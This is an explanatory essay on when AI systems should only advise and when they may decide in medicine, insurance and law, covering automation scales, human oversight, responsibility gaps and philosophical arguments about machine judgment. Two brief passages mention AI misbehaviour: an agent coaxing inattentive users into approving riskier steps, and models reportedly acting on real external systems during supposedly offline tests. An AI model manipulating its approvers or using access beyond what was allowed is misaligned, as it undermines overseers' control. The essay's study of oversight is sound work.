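# When machines should advise and when they may decide: criteria for high-stakes and moral decisions

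## What separates a machine that advises from a machine that decides?

Hospitals, courts, employers and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways when they make decisions about people. Some systems give advice, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a person decides what to do with it. Other systems produce outputs that take effect automatically. The choice between the two matters most for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can cause serious or irreversible harm to someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. People disagree about which of these decisions a machine should ever make and how good it would have to be first.

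### One prescription, four arrangements

The renewal of a prescription shows how much lies between advice and decision. Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years and will run out next week. Renewal is usually right. It is wrong for some patients, because lisinopril can harm a fetus and can push the potassium in the blood to dangerous levels when the kidneys are failing. A clinic could use an AI system in any of these ways:

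- The system summarises the patient's record, and the doctor decides.
- The system recommends renewal or refusal, and nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor signs.
- The system sends the renewal after 24 hours unless the doctor objects.
- The system issues the renewal alone.

Utah has a real version of this example. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes a pilot that covers about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure drugs.

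A system that only summarises or recommends provides decision support, meaning its output has no effect until a person with authority adopts it. A system makes an autonomous decision when its output takes effect without a person first approving that case. A system that issues the renewal alone does this. So does one that sends the renewal unless the doctor objects within 24 hours, because the order can go out without the doctor's approval, even though the doctor can stop it.

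A common vocabulary describes a person's role by their position relative to a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. A doctor who must sign each prescription renewal is in the loop, and one who watches renewals go out and can halt them is on the loop. If no doctor sees a case in time to change it, people are out of the loop, even if someone audits the totals every month. A doctor in or on the loop can perform human validation, which means checking the machine's output with the power to change or reject it.

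The difference between being in the loop and being on it matters when the doctor spends the whole day in surgery and reads nothing. If the doctor is in the loop, renewals need a signature, so some patients run out of tablets and miss doses. If the doctor is on the loop, silence counts as consent, so every patient gets tablets, including the one whose blood test last week showed too much potassium. Neither default is safe for everybody, so the clinic has to ask which mistake is worse and how often each would happen.

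Many systems both advise and decide. A clinic might let its software renew prescriptions in easy cases and pass doubtful ones to a doctor, a step known as escalation. The software then makes autonomous decisions about some patients and provides decision support for others. It also decides which patients go in which group, usually without a doctor's approval.

### Stages and levels of automation

In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote operation of undersea equipment. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Near the middle, the computer suggests one option; at the next level, it carries out that option if the person approves; at the level after that, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the person. The doctor's signature and the 24-hour veto are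 therefore on adjacent levels, although the line between decision support and autonomous decision runs between them.

A single scale doesn't show that a task has parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the lisinopril patient, gathering means fetching the record and the latest blood tests, analysis means working out that the kidneys are getting worse, choice means deciding whether to renew the prescription, and action means sending the order to the pharmacy.

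The four stages explain why some highly automated systems decide nothing. Electronic prescribing software sends an order to the pharmacy without human help, so its last stage is fully automatic, but it doesn't choose the drug. If a program instead picks the drug and a clerk types the order by hand, the machine has made the choice even though the action is manual.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The warning applies even to the summary, the mildest of the four arrangements, because automating the early stages of a decision can determine its outcome even when a person still makes the choice. A doctor who used to read the whole record now reads a page of extracts. If the extracts omit last week's potassium result, the doctor, though still free to choose, will probably choose wrongly.

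Newer scales deal with AI agents, which are systems that use software tools, such as a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role at each. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, and the agent acts only at the operator's direction. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives preferences and expert advice to an agent that leads, and may be unable to take control directly. An approver is contacted only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

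Two distinctions in this scheme are useful well beyond software agents. Feng and colleagues first separate autonomy from capability. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action, and a weak one may run alone on a narrow task. An accurate system therefore does not have to become an independent one, and someone has to justify making it independent. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends on the tools an agent can reach. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools has more agency even if it keeps asking its user for guidance.

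Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, because errors there have serious consequences and accountability is unclear when the user is absent. They would keep the approver level for work with many small, low-stakes choices. They also see a case for full autonomy where the material is so complex that human intervention would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. That exception matters for medicine and law, where people defend human review by saying it removes errors.

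The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. But the prescription example fits these levels awkwardly. A doctor who signs each recommendation could be an operator if the doctor does the rest of the work, or an approver if the system does everything except sign. The 24-hour veto has no obvious place, because an approver must act before the agent proceeds and an observer cannot stop an individual order.

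The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes both this scale and an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, who named their levels after the AI's role. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a user who contributes while the machine leads. A hospital that reads "consultant" in a product description could therefore be wrong about whether the person or the machine is in charge.

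### Ford's case for keeping AI as an adviser

Adam Ford, who runs the website Science, Technology and the Future, argues in an essay there that AI should serve as decision support in diagnosis, legal analysis and moral reasoning. People should check its output against lived experience, which is what they know from having gone through something themselves. This check is meant to make up for an experiential gap, the knowledge that a machine supposedly lacks because it has never felt anything. Ford would require a system to meet a substantially higher standard to decide without case-by-case approval than to give advice.

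A doctor can catch an advisory system's mistake before it reaches the patient, but nobody checks the decisions of a system that acts alone. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for the independent system, even if human feeling adds nothing to the doctor's judgement. Someone might also agree that machines lack human experience and still doubt that busy reviewers make up for it.

Ford's position depends on a person actually checking the AI's advice. If the advice is acceptable because a person validates it, then advice that nobody validates loses that justification, whatever the clinic calls it.

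### Formal and actual authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, as granted by a law, a contract or a job description. Actual authority is the power to determine what happens. In the prescription example, the doctor has formal authority whenever the system needs the doctor's signature. Whether the doctor also has actual authority depends on whether they evaluate the prescription before signing or simply approve it.

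If a doctor signs every prescription a system recommends without reading it, the system is deciding, because the prescriptions would be the same without the doctor. Psychologists call a milder form of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

Such a doctor is hard to spot from the usual statistics. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals and gets 30 wrong. A careful doctor catches 25 of the errors and overturns nothing else. This doctor's agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer reaches the same decision as the machine, is 97.5%. The doctor who signs everything has an agreement rate of 100%. The rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points, but that difference represents the 25 errors caught, which are the whole value of the review. To learn which kind of doctor it employs, a clinic has to look at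 the cases where the system was wrong.

Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about their approver level, where a user who has lost interest may approve things carelessly. They add that a badly aligned agent might exploit this by coaxing the user into approving riskier and riskier steps. They also criticise safety tests that treat an agent as less dangerous because it cannot complete a harmful task alone. An agent that needs only one easy click from the user is about as dangerous as one that needs no help.

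Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, and sort tasks by risk. They would let AI act alone on routine work, propose decisions under supervision on moderate-risk work, and only support people on high-risk work such as surgery. Wherever people keep authority, their choices must shape the outcome. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must allow a correction, and the corrected result must take effect. Liu and Xu also require that the person understand how the system reached its output. Without these conditions, a person's signature mainly serves to show whom to blame. Where blaming that person would be unfair, the result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

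People can also keep actual authority without approving every case. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study in which the AI developer Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent. Experienced users tended to let the agent approve its own steps instead of checking each one, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. By the definitions above, these users had moved from being in the loop to being on it. They may have had more control than a novice who clicks "approve" at every prompt. It is doubtful how far this applies to medicine, because a bad dose cannot always be reversed the way a bad code edit often can.

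A machine can also gain the power to decide through its connections to other systems, even without an inattentive reviewer. A clinic may call its system advisory but give it a working login to the pharmacy's ordering software. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several of its models had acted on other organisations' real systems during tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, because a configuration error had left the connection open. The same can happen when one program feeds another. A risk score that a hospital buys as advice becomes an autonomous decision if the booking software cancels appointments for everyone below a certain score. To find out what a system decides, one has to trace where its output goes and what happens there if no person acts.

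Written descriptions are a poor substitute for that tracing. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, a field that includes health, disaster response and public administration. Two language models labelled 177 candidate papers, classifying each paper's system as advisory, decision support, mixed, fully autonomous or not applicable. They agreed on 68.4% of the papers, compared with 83.1% when labelling the type of agent. Cohen's kappa for the autonomy labels was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then labelled 50 papers by hand and agreed with the two models on 68% and 74% of them.

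Nemkova and colleagues conclude that papers are ambiguous about where the machine's authority ends and the human's begins. The figures probably overstate the ambiguity somewhat. The models read only titles and abstracts, and the full papers may have been clearer. The labels also separate "advisory" from "decision support", so two raters could disagree about which applies while agreeing that a person decides. Kappa rises to 0.73 when near misses count as partial agreement, which suggests that many of the disagreements were this minor. Even so, the two models labelled roughly three papers in ten differently, and funders and most other readers also see little more than the abstract.

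Feng and colleagues propose setting an agent's autonomy level by testing how much user involvement it needs to complete a set of tasks. The agent first works without help, and if it reaches a chosen accuracy, it counts as fully autonomous. Otherwise a standby user offers approvals and refusals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that accuracy. The least involvement that suffices determines its level. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. The renewal rule would catch many of the unnoticed connections that turn advice into action. The test would be less effective against inattentive reviewers, because a user who approves a step without reading it can leave the same log entry as one who checked it.

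## Are there decisions no machine should make, however accurate it is?

An accuracy test like the one Feng and colleagues propose can settle the matter only for people who think accuracy is what counts. A sufficiently accurate machine would overcome some objections to machine decisions, but others would remain even if it never made a mistake.

An objection to letting a machine decide sets a "not yet" criterion if better performance would answer it, and a "never" criterion if no gain in accuracy would. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, gave a "not yet" criterion in Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), where he argued that people should stay in the loop until systems can show that leaving people out will usually be beneficial.

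People often ask for human control without specifying their objection to machine decisions. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, finds five common purposes behind the demand, including safety, dignity and responsibility, and argues that the right institution depends on the purpose. For example, an insurer that keeps a doctor involved in decisions for safety can drop the doctor once the machine is safer, but greater safety is no reason to do so if the doctor is there for the patient's dignity.

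In a hypothetical case, standard treatments have failed for a patient with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Her doctor asks her insurer to pay for a cell therapy that is probably her only chance of survival. The insurer's system finds that her policy doesn't cover the therapy and sends a refusal that no person has seen. The refusal is correct under the policy, and every experienced reviewer would have refused too, so the "not yet" worries don't apply. People who hold a "never" criterion have to explain what is still wrong with the refusal.

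### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In a 1976 book he argued that people should never let computers make certain important decisions. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), in its entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he separated deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is a computation that someone could in principle program. Choosing depends on judgment, which takes in things that no calculation includes, such as emotion. His argument runs roughly like this:

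- Some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, call for judgment.
- A computer can only calculate, and its intelligence will always be alien to human concerns.
- A decision reached on an alien basis is unacceptable even when it is correct.
- So nobody should give these decisions to a computer.

Weizenbaum granted that computers might sometimes reach correct answers, but said they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The philosopher James Moor quotes that passage to rebut it in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979).

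If Weizenbaum is right, the insurer must not let its system refuse the lymphoma patient, even though all those reviewers agree. Making a director answerable for the refusal wouldn't change this, because a calculation would still have decided the case. A reviewer could use the system's findings but would have to make the judgment personally.

Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A well-informed doctor from another culture may treat patients better than anyone in their own community can, and a computer that can't catch an infection may still be very good at decisions about infections. Moor also notes that the "bases" of a computer's decisions could mean its internal workings or the reasons it can give. Weizenbaum doesn't show that either must always be unacceptable.

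This works well against the idea that machines are bound to be incompetent, but less well against Weizenbaum's claim, since he had already conceded that the machine might be right. He still has to explain, though, what is wrong with a correct refusal backed by reasons that the patient's own doctor would accept, and calling its basis alien doesn't explain that. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* offers one possible explanation, which is that a machine cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons because it has never felt pain. Other writers have looked for an explanation that doesn't depend on what machines can feel.

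### Describing and evaluating

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2020) uses the meaning of a machine's output to separate the decisions it may make from those it should not. If a camera system labels a figure "man" and his luggage "black bag", the labels are descriptive. If it labels him "bad", the label is purely evaluative, and philosophers call such a term thin. "Suspicious" is a thick term because it is both descriptive and evaluative. It might mean that someone is alone, loitering and wearing a ski mask, and it also means that this is bad.

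Robbins argues that people use evaluative words to say how the world ought to be. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can see which considerations produced an output. If an opaque system applies evaluative words, people lose control over what counts as good or bad, and they may never learn that it labeled a man "suspicious" only because he was black. Robbins concludes that machines should only describe. A camera system may label a man "loitering" and "solitary", but a person should decide whether he is "suspicious".

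The lymphoma refusal could rest on a description or an evaluation, depending on the policy. If the policy covers only uses of the therapy that a regulator has approved, the system needs to find only that this patient's type of lymphoma isn't on the list, which is a description anyone can check. But if it covers whatever is "medically necessary", the system has to evaluate, because the phrase combines facts about the patient with a view of what is worth doing for her.

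Robbins would not let a machine make that second finding, even if a named person answered for it, because that person couldn't see the reasons either. His argument seems to leave room for the finding about the list, since the people who wrote the policy have already made the evaluation for every patient, and the machine reports a fact that triggers the policy. But the line between description and evaluation isn't always clear. Even "loitering", which Robbins treats as a description, suggests that the person has no good reason to be there.

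Robbins (2021) objects to the idea of remedying opacity by making machines explain their decisions. If people already know which considerations should settle a decision, he argues in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, they don't need AI to make it. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he also argues that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and that whether an evaluation is good depends on the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide.

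Moor had proposed a way to measure how well a machine makes decisions in 1979. Some decisions, such as which horse to bet on, have clear standards, so a record of wins is enough to judge by. Others, such as what grade a professor should give, have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count the "correct" grades, but a colleague can check the reasons for each one. Moor's example of a machine that could pass such a check was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It could explain how its roughly 200 rules had led to a recommendation, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

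Robbins could answer that people wrote MYCIN's rules, so the considerations were known in advance. Today's language models don't rely on such rules but still produce reasons on request, though these may not be the reasons behind the output. This may matter less for one patient, whose doctor can check a written justification against her record and the policy, whatever its source, than it does across thousands. If the system gradually came to treat "necessary" as "likely to add five years of life", nobody would have chosen that standard, and each refusal might still come with plausible reasons. The lack of justifications is therefore a "not yet" criterion, while the worry about who sets the standard would remain however much the machine improved.

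### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can foresee and control its behavior. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither could predict, so it would be unfair to blame them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so armies should not use such weapons. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sparrow and Flenady note that the question of responsibility now also arises when AI decides who goes to prison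 or who gets a housing loan.

For the insurer, the argument would be that someone must be able to answer for a wrongful refusal of life-saving treatment, and that only a person who could foresee and control the refusal can fairly do so. If a learning system makes the decision, there may be no such person, so the insurer should not let the system refuse anyone.

A gap in responsibility can open even when the people who built a system know its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders know that they are responsible but overrate the weapon. Similarly, the insurer's software vendor might know that the system misreads rare lymphomas and assume that the medical director checks those cases. The director might accept that refusals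 go out in the director's name but not know about the weakness.

An insurer can deal with this without putting a person back into every decision. It can name the director as answerable before the system runs, make the vendor disclose known weaknesses, and give the director the power to switch off automatic refusals for rare cancers. The law can also make the company pay for wrongful refusals even if nobody there was careless, as it often does with makers of defective products.

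Sparrow could object that paying for a harm is different from being to blame for it. But people already tolerate some harm that is nobody's fault. When a well-tested drug causes a reaction that nobody could have foreseen, the maker may have to compensate the patient, but few people conclude that doctors should stop prescribing drugs. War may be different if killing in war needs a justification that medicine doesn't.

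Assigning responsibility in advance has limits. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that responsibility requires a person either to make each decision or to delegate it specifically to the machine. He expected this to become hard as systems grew more flexible, because anyone who tells an assistant to go and solve a problem leaves a lot unsaid. An insurer that tells its system to "manage claims fairly" delegates far more than one that tells it to check a list.

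The person who takes responsibility must have actual authority over the system. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people whose main role is to take the blame for a system they only partly control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that control is especially doubtful when the system works at a speed and scale beyond human abilities. A director who must answer for 5,000 refusal letters a day cannot read them all, so it would be fair to blame the director for failing to test the system or act on complaints, but not for missing one bad letter.

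If those conditions are met, the machine may decide, and a person is responsible for the decision. The argument is also weak against the lymphoma refusal as described, because there is nothing to blame anyone for when a decision is correct.

### Recognition respect

Susienka is concerned with exactly these correct decisions, and refusal of cover for a life-saving treatment is one of her own examples. She relies on an idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, recognition respect, which is the respect that people deserve simply for being human moral agents. Her argument has four steps:

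- People deserve recognition respect when someone makes a decision that cuts to the core of their lives.
- Showing it requires a person to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this individual while understanding what it will do to their life.
- An AI system cannot do this, and a person who merely reports its output does not do it.
- So handing such a decision to AI denies the individual respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

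She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

A director who answers for the system's results would not satisfy her, because the director may never have heard of the lymphoma patient. She also doubts that giving a reviewer the power to override the machine would be enough, because the reviewer would be under pressure to conform and would be one step removed from the patient. She wants a person to make the decision and communicate it.

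Even so, she doesn't call for a ban. She accepts that a machine decision may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would let people have an AI judge if they preferred one, perhaps because human judges had treated them unfairly. She leaves the exact boundaries to public debate. Her view therefore amounts to a strong presumption against the automatic refusal, but a large enough benefit could outweigh that presumption.

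The presumption is also stronger in some relationships than in others. Susienka focuses on people who already have duties to the individual, such as a patient's doctor or a defendant's judge. An insurance reviewer who has never met the patient fits that description less well than her doctor does.

Human reviewers may not bear much of the weight of their decisions either. One who signs 200 refusals in a morning without learning the patients' names gives them no more recognition than software would. Susienka would agree that this is wrong, since she thinks people should feel something when they make a life-changing decision about someone else. But a legal right to a human decision might not fix the problem. A law can require a clinician to make every refusal, as some American insurance statutes do, but it can't make the clinician care. Her best answer is that an insurer can give a tired reviewer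 fewer cases and more time, while no amount of time would enable a machine to bear the weight.

Insisting on recognition could also lead to deaths. Suppose now that people and the machine don't always agree. Of 10,000 patients who ask for treatments their policies cover, the machine wrongly refuses 100, and human reviewers would wrongly refuse 300. If the insurer keeps the machine out to show respect, 200 more patients go without treatment they were entitled to. Most patients would probably give up some recognition to avoid being among them.

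The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by letting the machine's approvals take effect at once and sending every proposed refusal to a person. Wrongful refusals then cannot rise above 100, because the reviewer sees only patients whom the machine would have refused anyway. This takes staff time, causes some delay and may lead to some payments that the policies didn't require. Patients approved within seconds have little reason to complain that no person considered their case, and every refusal will have been decided by a person, provided that the reviewer doesn't just accept the machine's proposal.

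Susienka is less convincing when she objects that AI treats people as data points, and she goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The lymphoma patient learns something important about her own prospects if a doctor tells her that the therapy works for two in five people with her condition. Human reviewers rely on such figures too, and a system that reads her whole record may take in more of her particular circumstances than a reviewer with a one-page guideline.

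Susienka also thinks that people damage themselves when they hand these decisions over. People who apply a rule to one person after another keep asking whether it is a good rule. A reviewer who must tell a dying woman that her type of lymphoma isn't on the list may start to ask why the list is so short, whereas an automatic system could apply the same list for ten years without anyone having to face that question. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum had a related fear that computers were reinforcing pressures that led people to see themselves as more and more like machines. How much moral attention people would lose is an empirical question, and Susienka warns of the loss rather than measuring it. An insurer might preserve some of that attention by having a committee read a sample of refusals each month.

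### Judges who could be judged

Another argument for leaving judgment to humans comes from democracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be people who could be judged in turn. Their main case is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts a neighbour knows that they could one day change places. Citizens who judge one another in this way are governing themselves. A machine will never stand trial, so it cannot take part in this self-government and should not judge, however accurate its verdicts are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

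A sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), describes this as a reason of duty that would hold even if machines became better than people in every utilitarian sense. It adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

This argument rules out the machine completely in the lymphoma patient's case, because appointing a responsible director doesn't make the system capable of falling ill. But the argument fits some insurers better than others. In a public health service, the reviewer and the patient are fellow citizens who depend on the same rules. A private insurer's reviewer applies a contract and may have a far better policy than the patient's, so many human reviewers would also fail a test of role-reversibility.

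Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. It might therefore be necessary only when people judge. For example, if its purpose is to make those in power careful, a health service could require the ministers and managers who control its AI system to get their own care under it, so that they have good reason to fear its mistakes.

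That wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks role-reversal matters in itself. But the lymphoma patient seems to gain nothing from a reviewer who could have had lymphoma, unless this affects the decision or how she hears about it. Mercy might affect the decision if it led a reviewer to persuade the insurer to pay for a treatment the list excludes. An insurer could also program its system to make such exceptions. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably deny that this was mercy, although the patient would get the same treatment.

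### Moor's case for competence

Moor thought that people should settle most of these questions by finding out how well the machine does the job and what happens when they use it. He considered three general prohibitions and rejected each of them with a counterexample:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** If a computer's medical decisions would save many lives, that outweighs the pleasure and freedom of deciding for oneself.
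- **Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.** Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may be worth a loss of competence.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Suppose that computers drive far more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever people take over. It would then be better to prevent them from taking over.

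Moor held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how a machine has shown its competence and why, given human values, it is better to use the machine than a person. He also held that a computer can cause an outcome but cannot be morally or legally responsible for it. He describes a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. An insurer that tells the lymphoma patient "the system refused your request" may likewise be hiding that its managers chose a short list.

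By these standards, the insurer may let the system refuse the patient if careful testing shows that it does the job well and that using it has better consequences overall. People would have to answer for the choice to use it, but nobody would need to review her case before the system refused her.

Moor made one exception, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. These goals and values include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge all other decisions by them, so if a computer changed them, people would have no standard left for judging the change. This is the only "never" criterion in a theory of "not yet" criteria. At the insurer, people would still decide whether cost may count against a chance of survival, and how much.

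The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can follow this rule, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. One of Susienka's examples shows how this can happen. A bank's credit system may be designed to avoid risky borrowers rather than to assess each borrower accurately, so it turns away some people who would have repaid. Whoever sets its cut-off is judging whether it is worse to reject someone who would have repaid or to lend to someone who won't.

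People can set a cut-off openly, which would respect Moor's exception. A phrase like "medically necessary" is harder, because to apply it the system may have to weigh a small chance of several more years against months of severe side effects, a combination the people who wrote the policy never imagined. Moor expected his exception to limit computers very little, and he was willing to consider them for judicial decisions, so he probably thought that applying a priority was different from setting one. But if the policy doesn't rank longer life against less suffering, the machine has to set that priority itself when it decides the lymphoma patient's case.

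## Does a machine that has never lived a human life miss something?

To weigh a chance of several more years of life against months of severe side effects, someone has to judge how bad the side effects are. A human reviewer at the lymphoma patient's insurer has probably been sick, exhausted and frightened at some time. The insurer's system has only processed what other people wrote about such things. Ford thinks this difference gives people a reason to check what machines recommend. His argument goes roughly as follows:

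1. Suffering is bad because of how it feels.
2. A system that has never felt anything doesn't fully know how suffering feels.
3. Today's AI systems feel nothing.
4. So an AI system may miss part of what makes a harmful act wrong.
5. A person who has suffered knows the part that the system misses.
6. So a person who has suffered should check the system's output.

The opening claim relies on naturalistic moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, do not depend on what anyone thinks, and are facts about the natural world, such as how it feels to be burned. Someone who rejects this view need not accept the opening claim. If morality is a set of conventions, a machine can learn it from books. And an act that is wrong because it breaks a promise may be wrong even when nobody feels anything.

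People who agree that pain is bad disagree about why. *Pain, dislike and experience* (Kahane, 2009) discusses the view that pain is bad simply because people dislike it. Its supporters point out that a person could feel pain without minding it, and that such pain doesn't seem bad. If they are right, a machine without feelings can find out how bad a pain is by finding out how much people dislike it. Kahane replies that the badness could still lie in how pain feels, even if pain that nobody minds isn't bad, and Ford's position depends on Kahane being right about this.

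Ford's assumption that AI feels nothing is also open to doubt. The book *AI and Consciousness* predicts that machines that might be conscious will arrive before anyone can tell whether they are. Even a machine without feelings might understand morality, according to two philosophers cited in *Artificial Persons* (2026). Semler argues that AI systems may have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons, and Simonelli defends an account on which a system can understand concepts without being able to feel. On such an account, a system understands "cruel" if it can work out what follows from calling an act cruel and what would justify calling it that.

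### What Mary learns

Philosophers have long argued about whether someone could know everything about an experience except what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry describes a Martian, imagined by Herbert Feigl in 1958, who has no compassion but can predict everything people will say and do at a ceremony for the war dead. Feigl asked what the Martian would fail to know.

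The best-known version is Frank Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical information about colour vision, including which wavelengths reach the eye and what the brain does with them. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. But she already had all the physical information, so he concluded that there is more to know than physical information.

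Suppose an emergency department uses an AI system to decide which patients most urgently need pain relief. The system has data on nerves, drugs, and how millions of patients have described having kidney stones. Like Mary in her room, it has never had the experience it is an expert on, so what it lacks depends on what Mary learns when she leaves.

If Jackson's argument works, the system lacks a fact, and this reading helps Ford most. *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) applies Jackson's idea to ethics and argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, or knowledge of what there is reason to do. The emergency system would then lack knowledge of something that makes relief urgent.

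Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, but learns no new fact. If they are right, the emergency system could know every fact about kidney-stone pain and lack only a similar ability. That ability helps people reach answers, but a machine may reach the same answers in another way. A doctor might judge how unpleasant a new treatment will be by imagining it, while the system predicts this from what patients said about similar treatments. The system would be at the greatest disadvantage where nobody has reported anything similar. A surgeon can tell at once, by imagining it, that a drug that left patients paralysed but awake would be horrifying, while the system would have to infer this from what people have written about paralysis and about pain.

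Earl Conee objected to the ability reply with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between two reds she knows. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but until she does so, she doesn't know what it is like to see it, so the knowledge can't simply be the ability. Conee thought that Mary gains acquaintance, a direct familiarity with red that is neither a fact nor a skill.

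Most philosophers who think that everything is physical answer instead that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Suppose John has forgotten who he is. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but believes that he himself is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he is better informed, although he learns no new fact about where anyone is. If Mary is like John, the emergency system may already know the fact that makes pain bad, though not in the way a patient knows it.

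Of these readings, only Jackson's implies that the machine is missing a fact. Even then, the gap may not lead to any wrong decisions. Feigl's Martian could have predicted which patients would beg for relief and which would rather wait. A real scientist, the psychologist Knut Nordby, was in something like Mary's position, since he specialised in colour vision but saw no colours at all.

Ford accepts part of this. He grants that functional competence, the ability to produce the right outputs by whatever means, may be enough where people can verify the outputs in some other way. The emergency department can ask patients later how bad the pain was and compare their answers with the system's ranking, without needing a reviewer who has had a kidney stone.

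Some evidence of such competence comes from medicine. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AMIE, an AI system that talks with patients and suggests diagnoses. Specialist doctors rated it above primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors playing the patients did so on 24 of 26. The actors could judge how the system treated them, but because they were not living with the illness, they could not judge whether the system understood it.

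With this concession, Ford's argument applies mainly to judgments nobody can verify independently, such as how much a certain kind of life is worth to the person living it. In these cases, the reviewer's experience is supposed to make up for what the machine lacks, so it matters whether the reviewer has had the right experience.

### Whose experience does the checking?

A reviewer who has suffered doesn't automatically know what someone else is going through. Martine Nida-Rümelin showed why with a variation on the Mary thought experiment. Marianna leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a room with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but she still hasn't seen the sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue and to see red, but she doesn't know which of them other people see when they look up, and she might guess red. Similarly, a doctor who has broken a leg knows one kind of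 pain but may guess wrongly about what kind a patient feels.

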